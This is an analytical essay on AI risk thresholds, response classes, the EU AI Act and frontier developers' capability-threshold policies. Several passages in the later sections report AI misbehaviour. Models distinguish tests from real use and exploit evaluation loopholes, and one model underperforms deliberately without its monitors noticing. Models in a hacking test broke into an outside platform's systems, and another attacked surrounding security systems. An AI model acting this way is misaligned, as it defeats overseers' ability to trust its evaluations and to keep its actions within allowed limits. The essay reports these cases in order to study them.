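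*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attacks the concept more bluntly. It compares AI developers to a laboratory that has a 1% chance every month of starting a pandemic and excuses itself by pointing to other laboratories. A reader replied that with only three to ten frontier developers, one developer's marginal risk should be at most ten times smaller than the total. The author disagreed, giving the example of three developers that each independently have an 80% chance of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. Without the third developer it would be 96%, so the third developer's marginal risk is only 3.2 percentage points, about 1/31 of the total, although it is as reckless as the others.

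This shows that a developer can look safer because its competitors are dangerous. Koessler and colleagues have a related worry that each company will count its competitors' future models in the baseline and behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

The 3.2 points correctly measure how much one developer could achieve by stopping alone. They are a poor guide to how much risk is acceptable, because all three developers can make the same calculation and carry on. A limit on the total risk would solve this, but only someone with authority over all three could enforce it. Until someone has that authority, developers could at least report the risk against both a fixed and a current baseline, which would show how far the total has risen and what their own release changes.

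### The argument for risk thresholds

Most frontier developers don't set limits on risk at all. They set capability thresholds, levels of model ability that trigger specified safeguards. Koessler and colleagues propose a way to connect the two, and their argument can be put like this:

1. A system is acceptable or unacceptable because of the harm it might do, and its capabilities are only a proxy for this.
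2. Nobody can yet estimate the risks of advanced AI reliably enough to make a release decision on the estimate alone.
3. Developers can test capabilities more reliably than they can estimate risks.
4. Developers should therefore define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when they make decisions.

A cybercrime example shows why they consider risk thresholds more principled. Suppose 1,000 criminal groups each have a 2% chance per year of carrying out an attack that causes $10 million in damage. The expected damage is $200 million a year. If a developer decides that its model may add at most $50 million to this, the model may raise each group's chance of success to at most 2.5%. The developer can turn this limit into a capability threshold and test it in a trial where some people attempt the steps of an attack with the model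 and others without it. The model crosses the threshold if people who use it succeed more than 1.25 times as often as those who don't.

Now suppose there are 5,000 such groups. The same $50 million is used up when the chance of success rises to 2.1%, so the largest acceptable improvement in the trial is only a twentieth. The acceptable level of ability has fallen even though the model hasn't changed. A developer that started with the capability threshold would have had no reason to revise it. Ziosi and colleagues argue more generally that capability thresholds often leave out such outside factors, and that safeguards are then harder to justify because nobody has tied them to a particular way of doing harm.

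Many harms may not fit into a calculation like this. It is hard to say how many unfair loan refusals are acceptable. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a meeting at which experts warned that numbers can hide the value judgements behind a threshold. The warning is fair, and it also applies to capability thresholds. Deciding that a model may improve novices' success by a quarter also means deciding how much crime to allow, but the second decision is easier to miss.

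The second premise was well supported in 2024, for the same reasons that make the likelihood of AI hazards hard to grade. Some participants in the OECD meeting thought these reasons also ruled out copying the risk limits used in aviation and nuclear power, while others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. The premise now looks weaker for cyberattacks, where assessors have begun to estimate each step, than for engineered pandemics. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that assessors should always combine mapping how a hazard leads to harm with estimating how likely and how bad that harm is.

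The third premise has held up less well. The open-weight framework reports that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so capability tests can also be wrong. Even without such behaviour, the result may be unclear. Williams and colleagues note that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards while it was still working out whether the model had crossed the relevant threshold. Capability tests are probably still more reliable than risk estimates, but by less than before.

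If risk estimates are too unreliable to decide whether to release a model, they may also be too unreliable to set a capability threshold. In the example, a fivefold error in the number of criminal groups becomes a fivefold error in the permitted improvement. Turning a risk threshold into a capability threshold doesn't remove this uncertainty, but it means that people make the estimate before they know how the new model performed, when they have less reason to adjust it, and that outsiders have time to criticise it. Similarly, food inspectors measure the pesticide left on an apple and compare it with a maximum level, without having to estimate how many people the apple will make ill.

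The proposal seems right, though mainly because the alternatives are worse. Developers have largely ignored its first step. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, in late 2025 every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate in terms that outsiders could verify. Google DeepMind's score here fell after it revised its framework, partly because the new version let the company justify releases by comparing its risks with competitors'.

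Koessler and colleagues think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate choice to define risk thresholds, and that thresholds should guide decisions more directly if risk estimates improve.

### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

European law already requires some developers to show that their risks are acceptable. Article 9 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that helps judges interpret the law. They must reduce the risks until the residual risk "associated with each hazard" and the overall residual risk are both judged acceptable. Schuett concludes that a provider who can't achieve this has to stop developing or selling the system, although this isn't explicit in Article 9.

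The test for individual hazards and the test for overall risk can each detect problems the other could miss. A system with one serious hazard and few others might have a modest overall risk, but it would fail the test for that hazard. A system with hundreds of small hazards might pass every individual test and fail the overall one.

The phrase "judged acceptable" doesn't specify who judges, but initially it is the provider, who also wants to sell the product. For the standard, Schuett turns to ISO/IEC's Guide 51, which defines acceptable risk by reference to "the current values of society". A provider can't look these values up, because people accept far more danger from cars than from trains, and nobody has asked the public how often an AI system may give a judge bad advice. Schuett interprets "judged acceptable" in light of the Act's purpose, as requiring a high level of protection for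 health, safety and fundamental rights. He expected providers to use their own or other people's definitions until official standards gave more guidance.

The official standards are late. A provider that conforms to them could presume that it complies with the Act, but European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one as published, on quality management. The delay was one reason EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules in mid-2026. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

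Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, note that the European Commission hasn't published a method for calculating risk. They fear "risk hacking", in which providers choose whichever method makes their system look safest. For example, a provider might estimate a harm's probability as the share of tests in which it occurred. If no harm occurred in 100 tests, the estimate is zero, and the provider has a good reason not to run any more. A regulator could instead require providers to use the highest probability reasonably compatible with the results. At 95% confidence, this is about 3% after 100 harmless tests and 0.03% after 10,000, so the provider would gain by testing more.

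It is also unclear whether a provider may simply multiply probability by severity. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act puts severity first, because it bans some uses regardless of how often they would do harm. They also think that acceptability depends on a system's purpose. For example, employers may use AI to infer their workers' emotions only for medical or safety reasons. The intrusion may be just as great in those cases, but the benefit is larger.

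The final text has another gap because it confines Article 9 to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. When this limit was still a proposal, Schuett observed that it would narrow the risks for which providers are responsible. Read literally, it excludes a hazard that no design change can reduce, even though such a hazard may be the best reason not to release the system.

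It would be better to do as nuclear power does, where the operator estimates the risk and the regulator sets the limit. Some researchers want members of the public to help set the limits, which would also make the phrase "the current values of society" more precise.

### How accepted risks add up

Suppose a company identifies 200 independent hazards in an AI system and accepts each one because it has only a 0.1% chance per year of causing serious harm. The chance that at least one of them does so within a year is

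1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%.

The company's 18% annual risk resulted from 200 separate decisions that each looked reasonable, and nobody there decided to accept the total. Over five years, the risk is about 63%.

The hazards may not be independent, which would change the chance of at least one harm in a year. If all 200 had the same cause, such as a flaw in the underlying model, they might all do harm in the same year or not at all, and the chance would be 0.1%. If no two could happen in the same year, the chance would be 20%. The expected number of harms is 0.2 a year in all three cases, so a team can add up expected harms without knowing how the hazards are connected. It does need to know this if many harms at once would be much worse than the same harms spread over centuries.

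One remedy is to set a limit on the total risk and divide it among the hazards. If the company will accept a 1% chance per year of any serious harm, each of the 200 hazards can have about a 0.005% chance, or 1 in 20,000, which is twenty times stricter than the original limit. Regulators set the aviation limit this way. They wanted catastrophic failures of an aircraft's systems to happen no more than once in ten million flight-hours. They assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an aircraft could fail catastrophically in about 100 ways, and allowed each one a hundredth of the total, or once in a billion flight-hours. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a similar "risk budget" for AI, with a limit on the risk from each component of a system.

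Equal shares are easy to apply but can be wasteful, since some hazards are much cheaper to reduce than others. A limit on total risk lets engineers choose which hazards to reduce. Koessler and colleagues mention that American regulators replaced three separate limits for rocket launches with one. The old limits allowed 30 expected casualties per million launches from each of debris, toxic gas and blast. The combined limit is 100 per million launches, slightly more than the sum of the old ones, but a launch company must now consider the three hazards together.

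AI teams will find a risk budget harder to keep to, because they discover new hazards after release. If a team has divided its whole 1% among 200 known hazards, it has nothing left for the next one. It could reserve some of the budget for hazards it hasn't found, or tighten the existing limits each time the list grows. Both options are unpopular because they make a system that had passed look worse when it hasn't changed.

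If providers take it seriously, Article 9's test of overall residual risk should catch risks that add up within one system, but it doesn't cover the combined risk from many systems. A hundred providers could all comply with the law, each with a system that has a 0.5% chance of causing serious harm in a given year. If those risks are independent, the chance that at least one system causes serious harm that year is 39%.

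## Response classes: what each category obliges someone to do

A risk above the threshold requires action, so a response class is useful only if it specifies what must be done, who decides, and when the risk can leave the class. Suppose a company rates a chatbot's tendency to give wrong drug doses as "red". The team knows what to do next if red means that the product director must switch off medical answers until fewer than one in 100,000 is dangerous. But if it only means "serious concern", the team can discuss the problem, record the discussion and release the chatbot anyway.

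Each response class should specify an action, who makes the decision, and when a hazard can leave the class. Without an action, the class only labels the hazard. If no one is assigned the decision, engineers and managers can each assume that the other will stop the release. Without an exit condition, people tend to remove hazards from the class when they get tired of dealing with them.

### Who may accept a risk

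In MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense sorts hazards into four classes:

| | Frequent | Probable | Occasional | Remote | Improbable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | High | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Critical | High | High | Serious | Medium | Medium |
| Marginal | Serious | Serious | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Negligible | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low |

The class determines who may accept the risk. According to AcqNotes, a reference site on defence purchasing, the Department names these people in its acquisition instructions rather than in the standard. A programme manager can accept low and medium risks. Serious risks go to the programme executive officer, who oversees several related programmes, and high risks go to the component acquisition executive, who runs purchasing for a whole service, such as the Army. For serious and high risks, a representative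 of the system's users must also formally agree beforehand.

None of these classes forbids a risk, and even a vehicle with a high risk can go into service if a sufficiently senior official signs for it. The classes mainly take the decision away from the people under most pressure to finish. A programme manager whose project is late has a stronger reason to call a risk acceptable than an executive with dozens of projects. Asking an executive also takes time, so the manager has a reason to get the risk graded medium, either by adding safeguards or by arguing for the lower grade.

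An official's acceptance of a risk holds only for a given configuration of the system in a given environment, according to NDIA's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), a briefing from an American defence-industry association. A chatbot developer who followed this rule would need a new acceptance after retraining the model, letting it send emails or opening it to schoolchildren. That would be tedious for a company that updates its models every few weeks, but without such a rule, a manager's approval of one model may end up covering a quite different one.

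The names of the classes matter much less than these rules. At the test centre mentioned earlier, the Air Force relabels the standard's serious risks as medium, and its medium and low risks as low. This is confusing, but the duties for the relabelled medium class are clear. A group or division commander must approve the risk, nobody outside the centre needs to be consulted, and the centre reviews the hazard every two years and whenever someone modifies the system.

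### Which safeguards to try first

The Department of Defense also ranks safeguards in order of preference. Suppose an AI agent that maintains a company's software might delete the company's customer database.

| Order of preference | What it could mean for the agent |
|---|---|
| 1. Eliminate the hazard through the choice of design | Give the agent no access to the live database |
| 2. Change the design to reduce the risk | Let the agent edit single records but not delete whole tables |
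| 3. Add protective features or devices | Run a separate program that intercepts deletion commands |
| 4. Provide warning devices | Alert an operator when the agent issues such a command |
| 5. Use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment | Teach staff to check the agent's plans |

A programme should eliminate the hazard if it can. Otherwise it works down the list of measures, within the limits of cost, schedule and performance. Measures that depend on people's reactions come last, as in Guide 51.

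The order is harder to apply to a language model's own behaviour. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is a design change, so it ranks above a separate filter. But users can sometimes persuade a trained model to comply, and a simple filter might stop more dangerous requests. Developers also have to test whether retraining has removed a behaviour, whereas engineers know that a sharp edge is gone once they have redesigned the machine without it. The order is still a good starting point for AI, mostly because it puts the cheapest safeguards, such as usage policies, last.

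### OpenAI's four decisions

Khlaaf and colleagues assigned every combination of severity and likelihood in the Codex analysis to one of four decisions:

| Decision | Ratings |
|---|---|
| Unacceptable: stop operations and rectify immediately | 1A, 1B, 1C, 2A, 2B, 3A |
| Undesirable: upper management decides whether to accept or reject the risk | 1D, 2C, 2D, 3B, 3C |
| Acceptable with management review | 1E, 2E, 3D, 3E, 4A, 4B |
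| Acceptable without review | 4C, 4D, 4E |

OpenAI's table rates 2D, 3A and 3C one class stricter than the military matrix does. More importantly, nobody has the authority to accept a risk in its top class. The Department of Defense would look for a more senior official to accept such a risk, but OpenAI's table requires the work to stop. For a model that hasn't been released yet, stopping operations presumably means holding back the release.

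The four decisions only partly meet the test of specifying an action, who decides on it and what ends it. The unacceptable class has a clear action, but the table doesn't specify who orders the stop or what rating would end it. The undesirable class has a decision-maker but no criteria for the decision, so two executives could reach opposite conclusions about the same hazard and both be following the table. The table also doesn't specify what happens after upper management rejects a risk, or whether a manager who reviews an "acceptable" risk can overrule the rating. OpenAI may have had internal rules that covered these gaps, but a company that copies the table will have to write its own.

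### From 2B to 2C

The biased-code hazard begins when someone uses Codex to write a program that classifies people by gender, race or another sensitive characteristic. The model might generate code that allows for only two genders, so the finished application misgenders some users. Khlaaf and colleagues worried that programmers would make this worse by treating the generated code as the standard way to do things.

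They listed four safeguards: restricting who may use the model and for what, blocking some completions, documenting the model's limits, and choosing the training data more carefully. To check that these work, they proposed red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave, and repeated evaluation for as long as the product exists. For the insecure-code hazard, they proposed red teaming and having people judge whether the model does what its users intend.

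The move from 2B to 2C only changes both hazards from "unacceptable" to "undesirable", and upper management can still refuse to accept them.

A critical hazard must be improbable (2E) to be acceptable with only a management review. Suppose the safeguards cut the chance of harm from 1 in 50 to 1 in 500. On the military likelihood bands, that tenfold reduction moves the hazard from "probable" to "occasional" (2C). To reach "improbable", the chance would have to fall below 1 in a million, another 2,000-fold reduction. A code scanner and some documentation seem unlikely to achieve this.

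The other way to move a hazard out of the undesirable class is to reduce its severity. If OpenAI kept Codex away from code that handles personal data, a leak might be less harmful. But an occasional hazard is still undesirable at the third severity grade, so severity would have to fall two grades, from critical to minor. Neither approach looks realistic for insecure code, so it would probably stay in the undesirable class for the product's lifetime. For hazards like these, upper management's decision matters more than the rating, and that decision depends partly on how useful the product is.

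The Department of Defense ranks safeguards, but Khlaaf and colleagues didn't, because costs and model capabilities differ between systems. They suggested choosing safeguards by ALARP instead. They also separated safeguards that a developer could put in place immediately from those that need long-term research, and warned that the immediate ones don't necessarily address the worst risks. A team could finish all the immediate safeguards and still have its most serious hazard at 2B.

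### Sorting hazards by how people can check them

The Codex decisions require a severity and a likelihood. The Siemens method, which lists root causes, initially uses neither. Schnitzer and colleagues instead sort hazards by how someone can check whether each one is under control.

| Kind of hazard | Number on the list | Example | How to assess it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 11 | Overfitting, where a model adapts too closely to its training data | A metric and a threshold |
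| Socio-technical | 3 | Harm to users' privacy | A metric and a threshold, chosen with human judgement about social and cultural values |
| Procedural | 10 | Poor choice of model design | A documented justification, which a second person checks |

A team can easily measure overfitting by comparing the model's performance on its training data with its performance on new data. Measuring how often a model reveals private details is harder, because the team first has to decide which details count as private, and people in different countries may disagree. No metric can show that a developer chose the wrong kind of model for a problem, so the developer has to write down the reasons for the choice, and somebody else judges whether they make sense.

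The method also assigns each hazard to one or more of five stages in a system's life, from planning to maintenance, which determines when to act on it. The team repeats the process at each stage. The developer is mainly responsible for hazards that concern the AI software itself. Hazards that concern the wider application, including the hardware and the surroundings, require a more varied team that includes experts in the field.

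A hazard leaves the process when it meets its acceptance criterion, such as a maximum error rate. Schnitzer and colleagues want data scientists, domain experts and business representatives to set this criterion together, and to make it stricter where mistakes have worse consequences. A medical system that misses a disease should have a lower error limit than a hiring tool that overlooks a suitable applicant.

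If the team can't meet the criterion, it has to notify the developer and add further safeguards. But the Siemens method has no equivalent of "stop operations", so a team could document that a hazard is intolerable, add a safeguard that helps a little and carry on. The kind of hazard also doesn't show how urgent it is. Overfitting is a technical hazard in both a film recommender and a cancer detector, but only in the detector could it kill someone. A company using the method would therefore also need something like the Codex table, with ratings based on the harm each root cause could lead to.

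### The power-grid fault detector

Schnitzer and colleagues tried the method on the neural network that looks for ground faults in power lines. The network alerts a human operator, who decides what to do. They worked through four hazards:

| Hazard | Kind | Assessment | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory data bias | Socio-technical | Irrelevant, because the data contain only voltage and current | None |
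| Lack of robustness | Technical | Compare performance on ordinary data and on simulated noisy data | Retrain on the noisy data and test again |
| Unsuitable degree of transparency for users | Procedural | Judge what information grid experts need | Show operators each alarm and the data behind it |
| Data drift | Technical | Regularly compare the training data with data from operation | Retrain if they differ too much |

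For robustness, the team would set a limit on how much worse the detector may perform when its measurements are noisy. Suppose the limit is a drop of 5 percentage points. If the detector finds 95% of faults in ordinary data and 80% in noisy data, it fails. If retraining changes the figures to 94% and 91%, the drop is 3 points and it passes. But it would also pass if retraining changed them to 84% and 80%, a drop of 4 points, although it would now be worse on ordinary data and no better on noisy data. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore check overall performance again after retraining. They warn more generally that a safeguard against one hazard can make another worse.

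The response to the transparency hazard is less convincing. Operators need to understand the alarms because a wrong decision could shut down the power grid, so a dashboard shows them the measurements that led to each one. It doesn't show why the network reported a fault from those measurements. Schnitzer and colleagues note that even specialists find these faults hard to identify, which is the reason for building the detector. An operator who looks at the same measurements may therefore have little basis for overruling the detector. A better test would be to show operators a mixture of correct and false alarms and count how many they can tell apart.

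The evidence for the method as a whole is thin. Schnitzer and colleagues simulated its use by interviewing the project's lead data scientist and domain expert in three sessions totaling four hours. They explained that the team would need to set a maximum tolerable drop in performance, but they didn't set one themselves. They then assumed that the detector had failed in order to describe the response.

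The case mostly shows that people can talk through the framework's steps in half a day, although the team concludes that it shows the framework is effective. The case also barely tests the framework on two of the three kinds of hazard, because the team dismissed the only socio-technical hazard before assessing it, and the account of the procedural hazard doesn't mention a second person checking anything. A real trial would apply the framework to one project and an ordinary review to a similar one, and compare how many problems each found before release.

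### What followed the Siemens method

Some of the same researchers have since worked on the step before assessment, deciding what belongs on the list. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) splits the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems into 87 requirements. Only 27 of them (31%) directly address something that can go wrong with AI in particular, such as biased data. Another 40 require a process, and 20 require documents. All 18 requirements in Article 9, on risk management, concern processes.

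Most of the law's requirements can therefore be checked only like the 2023 method's procedural hazards, by reading what the provider wrote and judging whether it makes sense. This gives providers flexibility, but a company with tidy records and a bad model could satisfy many of the requirements.

Schnitzer and colleagues used the requirements to derive a list of 40 sources of risk, including poisoned training data and people's tendency to trust machines too much. The process was more rigorous than the power-grid interviews. Four people classified every requirement independently, and their agreement on which ones concern AI risks scored 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But all four worked in AI at the same institution, and a lawyer might have read the text differently.

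The new list leaves out changes in a system's data after release, because the requirements don't explicitly mention them. A provider who used it as a checklist could miss data drift, one of the four hazards in the power-grid example. Schnitzer and colleagues warn that the list is only a minimum, since Article 9 requires providers to look for all foreseeable risks.

Other groups have built larger inventories, including the MIT AI Risk Repository and the AI Risk Atlas. Schnitzer and colleagues plan to compare these and their own 2023 list with the law. Companies already use such inventories to identify risks, but they still have to decide what each entry obliges someone to do.

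### Sorting by use in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act attaches duties to uses of AI before anyone has scored a hazard. A company that sells software for sorting job applications is in the high-risk tier because of what the software is for, even if it has never treated an applicant unfairly. The European Commission distinguishes four tiers:

| Tier | Examples | Duty | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring, emotion recognition at work or school, "nudification" apps | Don't sell or use the system for this | Since 2 February 2025, or 2 December 2026 for nudification apps and child sexual abuse material |
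| High | Sorting CVs, scoring exams or borrowers, robot-assisted surgery | Manage risks, use good data, keep logs and documents, and ensure human oversight, accuracy and security | From 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Transparency | Chatbots, deepfakes | Tell people that they are dealing with a machine, and label certain content | Since 2 August 2026, with extra time until 2 December 2026 for marking the output of older generators |
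| Minimal | Spam filters, AI in video games | None | |

Gasiola and colleagues count only three tiers, because they don't regard the transparency duties as a separate level of risk. They match each tier to a standard way of managing risk: the EU avoids unacceptable risks, reduces high ones and accepts minimal ones.

As of December 2026, the high-risk tier doesn't yet oblige anyone to do anything. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the tier's duties, partly because the standards were late and partly because many countries hadn't set up the bodies that would check compliance.

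The high-risk rules also won't cover many existing systems. If a system is already on the market when the rules take effect, they apply only once someone significantly changes its design. Suppose two companies release similar hiring tools, one in November 2027 and the other in January 2028. The second company has to comply, but the first doesn't unless it significantly changes its tool's design, which gives it a reason not to improve the tool. Providers and users of systems meant for public authorities don't get this indefinite exemption and must comply by August 2030.

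The unacceptable tier, by contrast, is fully in force. Its newest ban covers AI that creates child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). A company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

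This ban depends on a system's design and safeguards as well as its use. It covers systems designed to make such images, and also general image generators if people can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the images with them and the provider has no adequate safeguards. A provider can therefore take a general generator out of the banned category by adding filters, much as OpenAI could take a hazard out of the "stop" class. The European Union considers safeguards adequate if they match the state of the art and prevent the images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. It gives no number for "sufficiently", so providers and regulators will still have to argue about a likelihood threshold.

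### The case for sorting by use

The best argument for sorting by use is that it works when nobody can estimate likelihood. Lawmakers can see that being shut out of a job is serious without knowing how often a hiring tool will discriminate. Under the severity-first approach that Gasiola and colleagues see in the Act, a regulator spends money on estimating a harm's probability only if the harm would be severe enough. Multiplying severity by probability from the start could put an extremely severe but unlikely violation of rights in the lowest tier.

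Sorting by use also means that the company that would profit from a low rating doesn't make the initial classification. OpenAI's staff rated Codex and its management decided what to do about the ratings, whereas the maker of a hiring tool can't lower the rating assigned to hiring. Companies can also find out their duties before they build anything, which is hard if the duties depend on test results.

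The tiers can also reflect a system's benefits. As Gasiola and colleagues read the Act, lawmakers weighed the expected harm without regulation, the value of the system's purpose, how much regulation would reduce the harm, and what regulation would cost. They then chose the lightest tier that left an acceptable risk. For example, a system that falls under the exception to the ban on inferring workers' emotions is still classed as high-risk.

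### The case against it

The most obvious objection is that uses are a crude guide to harm. A hiring tool that ranks twenty applicants for a bakery is in the same tier as one that screens millions. The severity-first approach also tends to overlook mild but very common harms. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of social media posts that each affect a user's mental health slightly. A regulator who estimates probabilities only for severe harms may never add up these small effects.

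Sorting by use also depends on how a company describes its product. Under the amended Act, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A system meant solely for convenience, efficiency or helping users doesn't qualify. The EU made this change out of a reasonable concern that the old definition could put harmless systems in the high-risk tier. But if a company sells the Siemens fault detector to prevent wildfires, the detector is probably a safety component of critical infrastructure and therefore high-risk. If the company sells the same network as a way for engineers to find faults faster, it might not be classed as high-risk, although a missed fault would start the same fire. Authorities can challenge the description, but they usually see a product only once it is on the market.

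The Act also lets a company take a system out of the high-risk tier, and so avoid most of the duties, if its use is on the sensitive list but the company judges that it poses no significant risk, perhaps because it only performs a narrow clerical task. This exemption is necessary because without it, a program that sorts job applications by date would need the same safeguards as one that rejects applicants. But it brings back the problem that classifying systems by use was supposed to solve, since the company estimates its own risk and has a reason for risk hacking. An independent check of these exemptions would help, at least for systems that affect many people.

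Lists also go out of date. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its ban on nudification apps didn't apply until 28 months later, when such apps were already widespread. The European Commission can add new high-risk uses to the sensitive list if they are at least as risky as those already there, but it still hasn't published a method for judging that.

Sorting AI systems by use seems a good way for a law to decide who has to examine their hazards, but a poor way to decide what to do about each one. Article 9 of the Act partly addresses this by requiring providers of high-risk systems to assess individual hazards. Sorting by use is least suited to general-purpose models, because the same model can write a poem, screen job applicants and look for flaws in a bank's software. The Act has separate rules for the developers of these models, with extra duties when a model is very capable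 or very widely used.

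## Capability thresholds as response classes for general-purpose models

Leading developers of general-purpose models sort hazards by what a model can do, because they can test its abilities before they know how customers will use it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from the evaluation group METR, lists twelve companies with policies built around capability thresholds.

Developers have good reasons to use capability thresholds. People can describe an ability concretely and argue about whether a model has it, which is harder to do with a probability. Thresholds also give some warning. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), work on safeguards starts when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, before anyone has formally decided that it has. Older industries mostly learned from accidents, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray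 et al., 2025) points out that this may not work if the first accident is irreversible or global.

### From an ability to a safeguard

The reasoning behind a threshold has several steps. For biological weapons, it goes roughly like this:

1. The model can guide someone with basic scientific training through making a known biological weapon.
2. Some people who want such a weapon fail today because they lack that guidance.
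3. With the model, more of them would succeed, and an attack could kill thousands.
4. Certain safeguards would keep the guidance from them, so the developer must have those safeguards in place before release.

The first step depends on testing. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses and gives it the best available tools. It treats the result as a lower bound because users may later find ways to draw out more capability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a summary of its practices written partly for regulators, states that some tests can rule out that a model has crossed a threshold but can't establish that it has. For example, a model that fails textbook questions about viruses won't get a novice through the laboratory work, but one that answers them all might still be little help when an experiment goes wrong. As a precaution, OpenAI treats a model as over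 the threshold if it can't rule that out.

A reassuring test result can mislead if the model hides its ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could deliberately underperform in tests without the company's monitors noticing. Testers had pushed the model to evade the monitors in these trials, so they show that Astra can do this, not that it tends to.

The second step depends on conditions outside the model, which can change. If a supplier of dangerous materials stops screening its customers, the same model becomes more dangerous without crossing any threshold. Few developers watch for such changes. Stelling and colleagues gave nine of the twelve companies 10% or less for monitoring outside factors such as attackers' abilities. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50%.

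The danger a model poses also depends on who has access to it. A model that only 200 vetted scientists can use is much less dangerous than the same model with weights that anyone can download, but the two are equally capable and therefore in the same class. OpenAI considers access when it chooses safeguards. Restricting a model to trusted users counts as a safeguard, and publishing the weights counts as a new deployment that may need a new assessment. Leaving access out of the classification seems reasonable because it keeps the trigger simple, but it means two models in the same class can need very different safeguards.

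The third step works for misuse because the attacker supplies the intent. If the model itself might do the harm, its tendencies matter as much as its abilities. In July 2026, OpenAI models that were taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a later test based on the incident, in which models could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, attempted such an attack in 56% of the tests when run without its production safeguards. Astra never did, although it is the better hacker, so a ranking based only on ability would have rated it the riskier model.

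The absence of observed failures is encouraging, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that it doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings, particularly as the model may detect when it is being tested.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) partly solves this problem by using "capability or usage" thresholds. One threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, have extensive access to sensitive assets, and are moderately able to act on their own and conceal what they do. A model can cross this threshold without becoming more capable if a company gives it more access.

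Before any of these steps, the developer has to decide which abilities to track. OpenAI requires a plausible route to severe harm, a way to measure the ability, an outcome that wasn't possible with the tools of 2021, and damage that is either immediate or impossible to remedy. On this basis it tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. Because the ability must be measurable, a hazard can be left off the list when nobody has a good test for it. Requiring immediate or irreversible damage also tends to exclude harms that build up slowly, such as a biased medical model that hospitals gradually come to depend on.

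### Biological weapons in three frameworks

The published policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all cover help with biological weapons. OpenAI's dates from April 2025 and Anthropic's from July 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April 2026, but the table gives the trigger from its September 2025 version.

| Class | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | Meaningful help for someone with basic relevant training to create a known biological or chemical threat | Strong security during development, and safeguards against misuse before external release |
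| OpenAI, "Critical" | Help for an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the ability to complete the whole production cycle without a person | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Significant help for someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and deploy it | Filters, special access for trusted users, red teaming and security at least as strong as the current ones |
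| Anthropic, novel weapons | Ability to stand in for the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need | Equally strong protections over a wider range of uses, and policy advice to governments |
| Google DeepMind, first critical level | Help for actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale | Security measures, and a documented argument that release is safe enough |

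The lower thresholds look similar but could classify the same model differently. OpenAI's concerns creating a threat, while Anthropic's also requires help with deploying it. A model that enables a novice to produce an agent but doesn't help release it would be "High" at OpenAI and might not cross Anthropic's threshold. Google DeepMind's trigger mentions expected harm, which makes it closer to a risk threshold. In principle, better public defences or a larger number of potential attackers would affect whether a model meets it, but someone would have to estimate those factors.

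OpenAI and Anthropic avoid one of the problems with marginal risk by using fixed baselines. OpenAI compares the help a model gives with the help available from 2021 tools. For novel weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A new model can therefore meet either threshold even if last year's model was nearly as dangerous.

The companies differ more on AI that speeds up AI research. One of Anthropic's triggers is a doubling of the rate of progress. If models normally improve ninefold in a year, counting both computing power and better methods, a doubled rate means 9 × 9, or 81-fold. One of OpenAI's triggers for "Critical" is producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, sustained for several months. By Anthropic's method, five times the usual pace would be 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold a year. The comparison is rough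 because the starting points differ, but Anthropic's trigger would probably be met much earlier. OpenAI's requires a stronger response, which is to halt development.

In all three companies, insiders make the decision. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the process. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" had the final say, and the company describes its current governance as similar. Google DeepMind added a governance section in April. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls that section thin, with limited accountability to outsiders.

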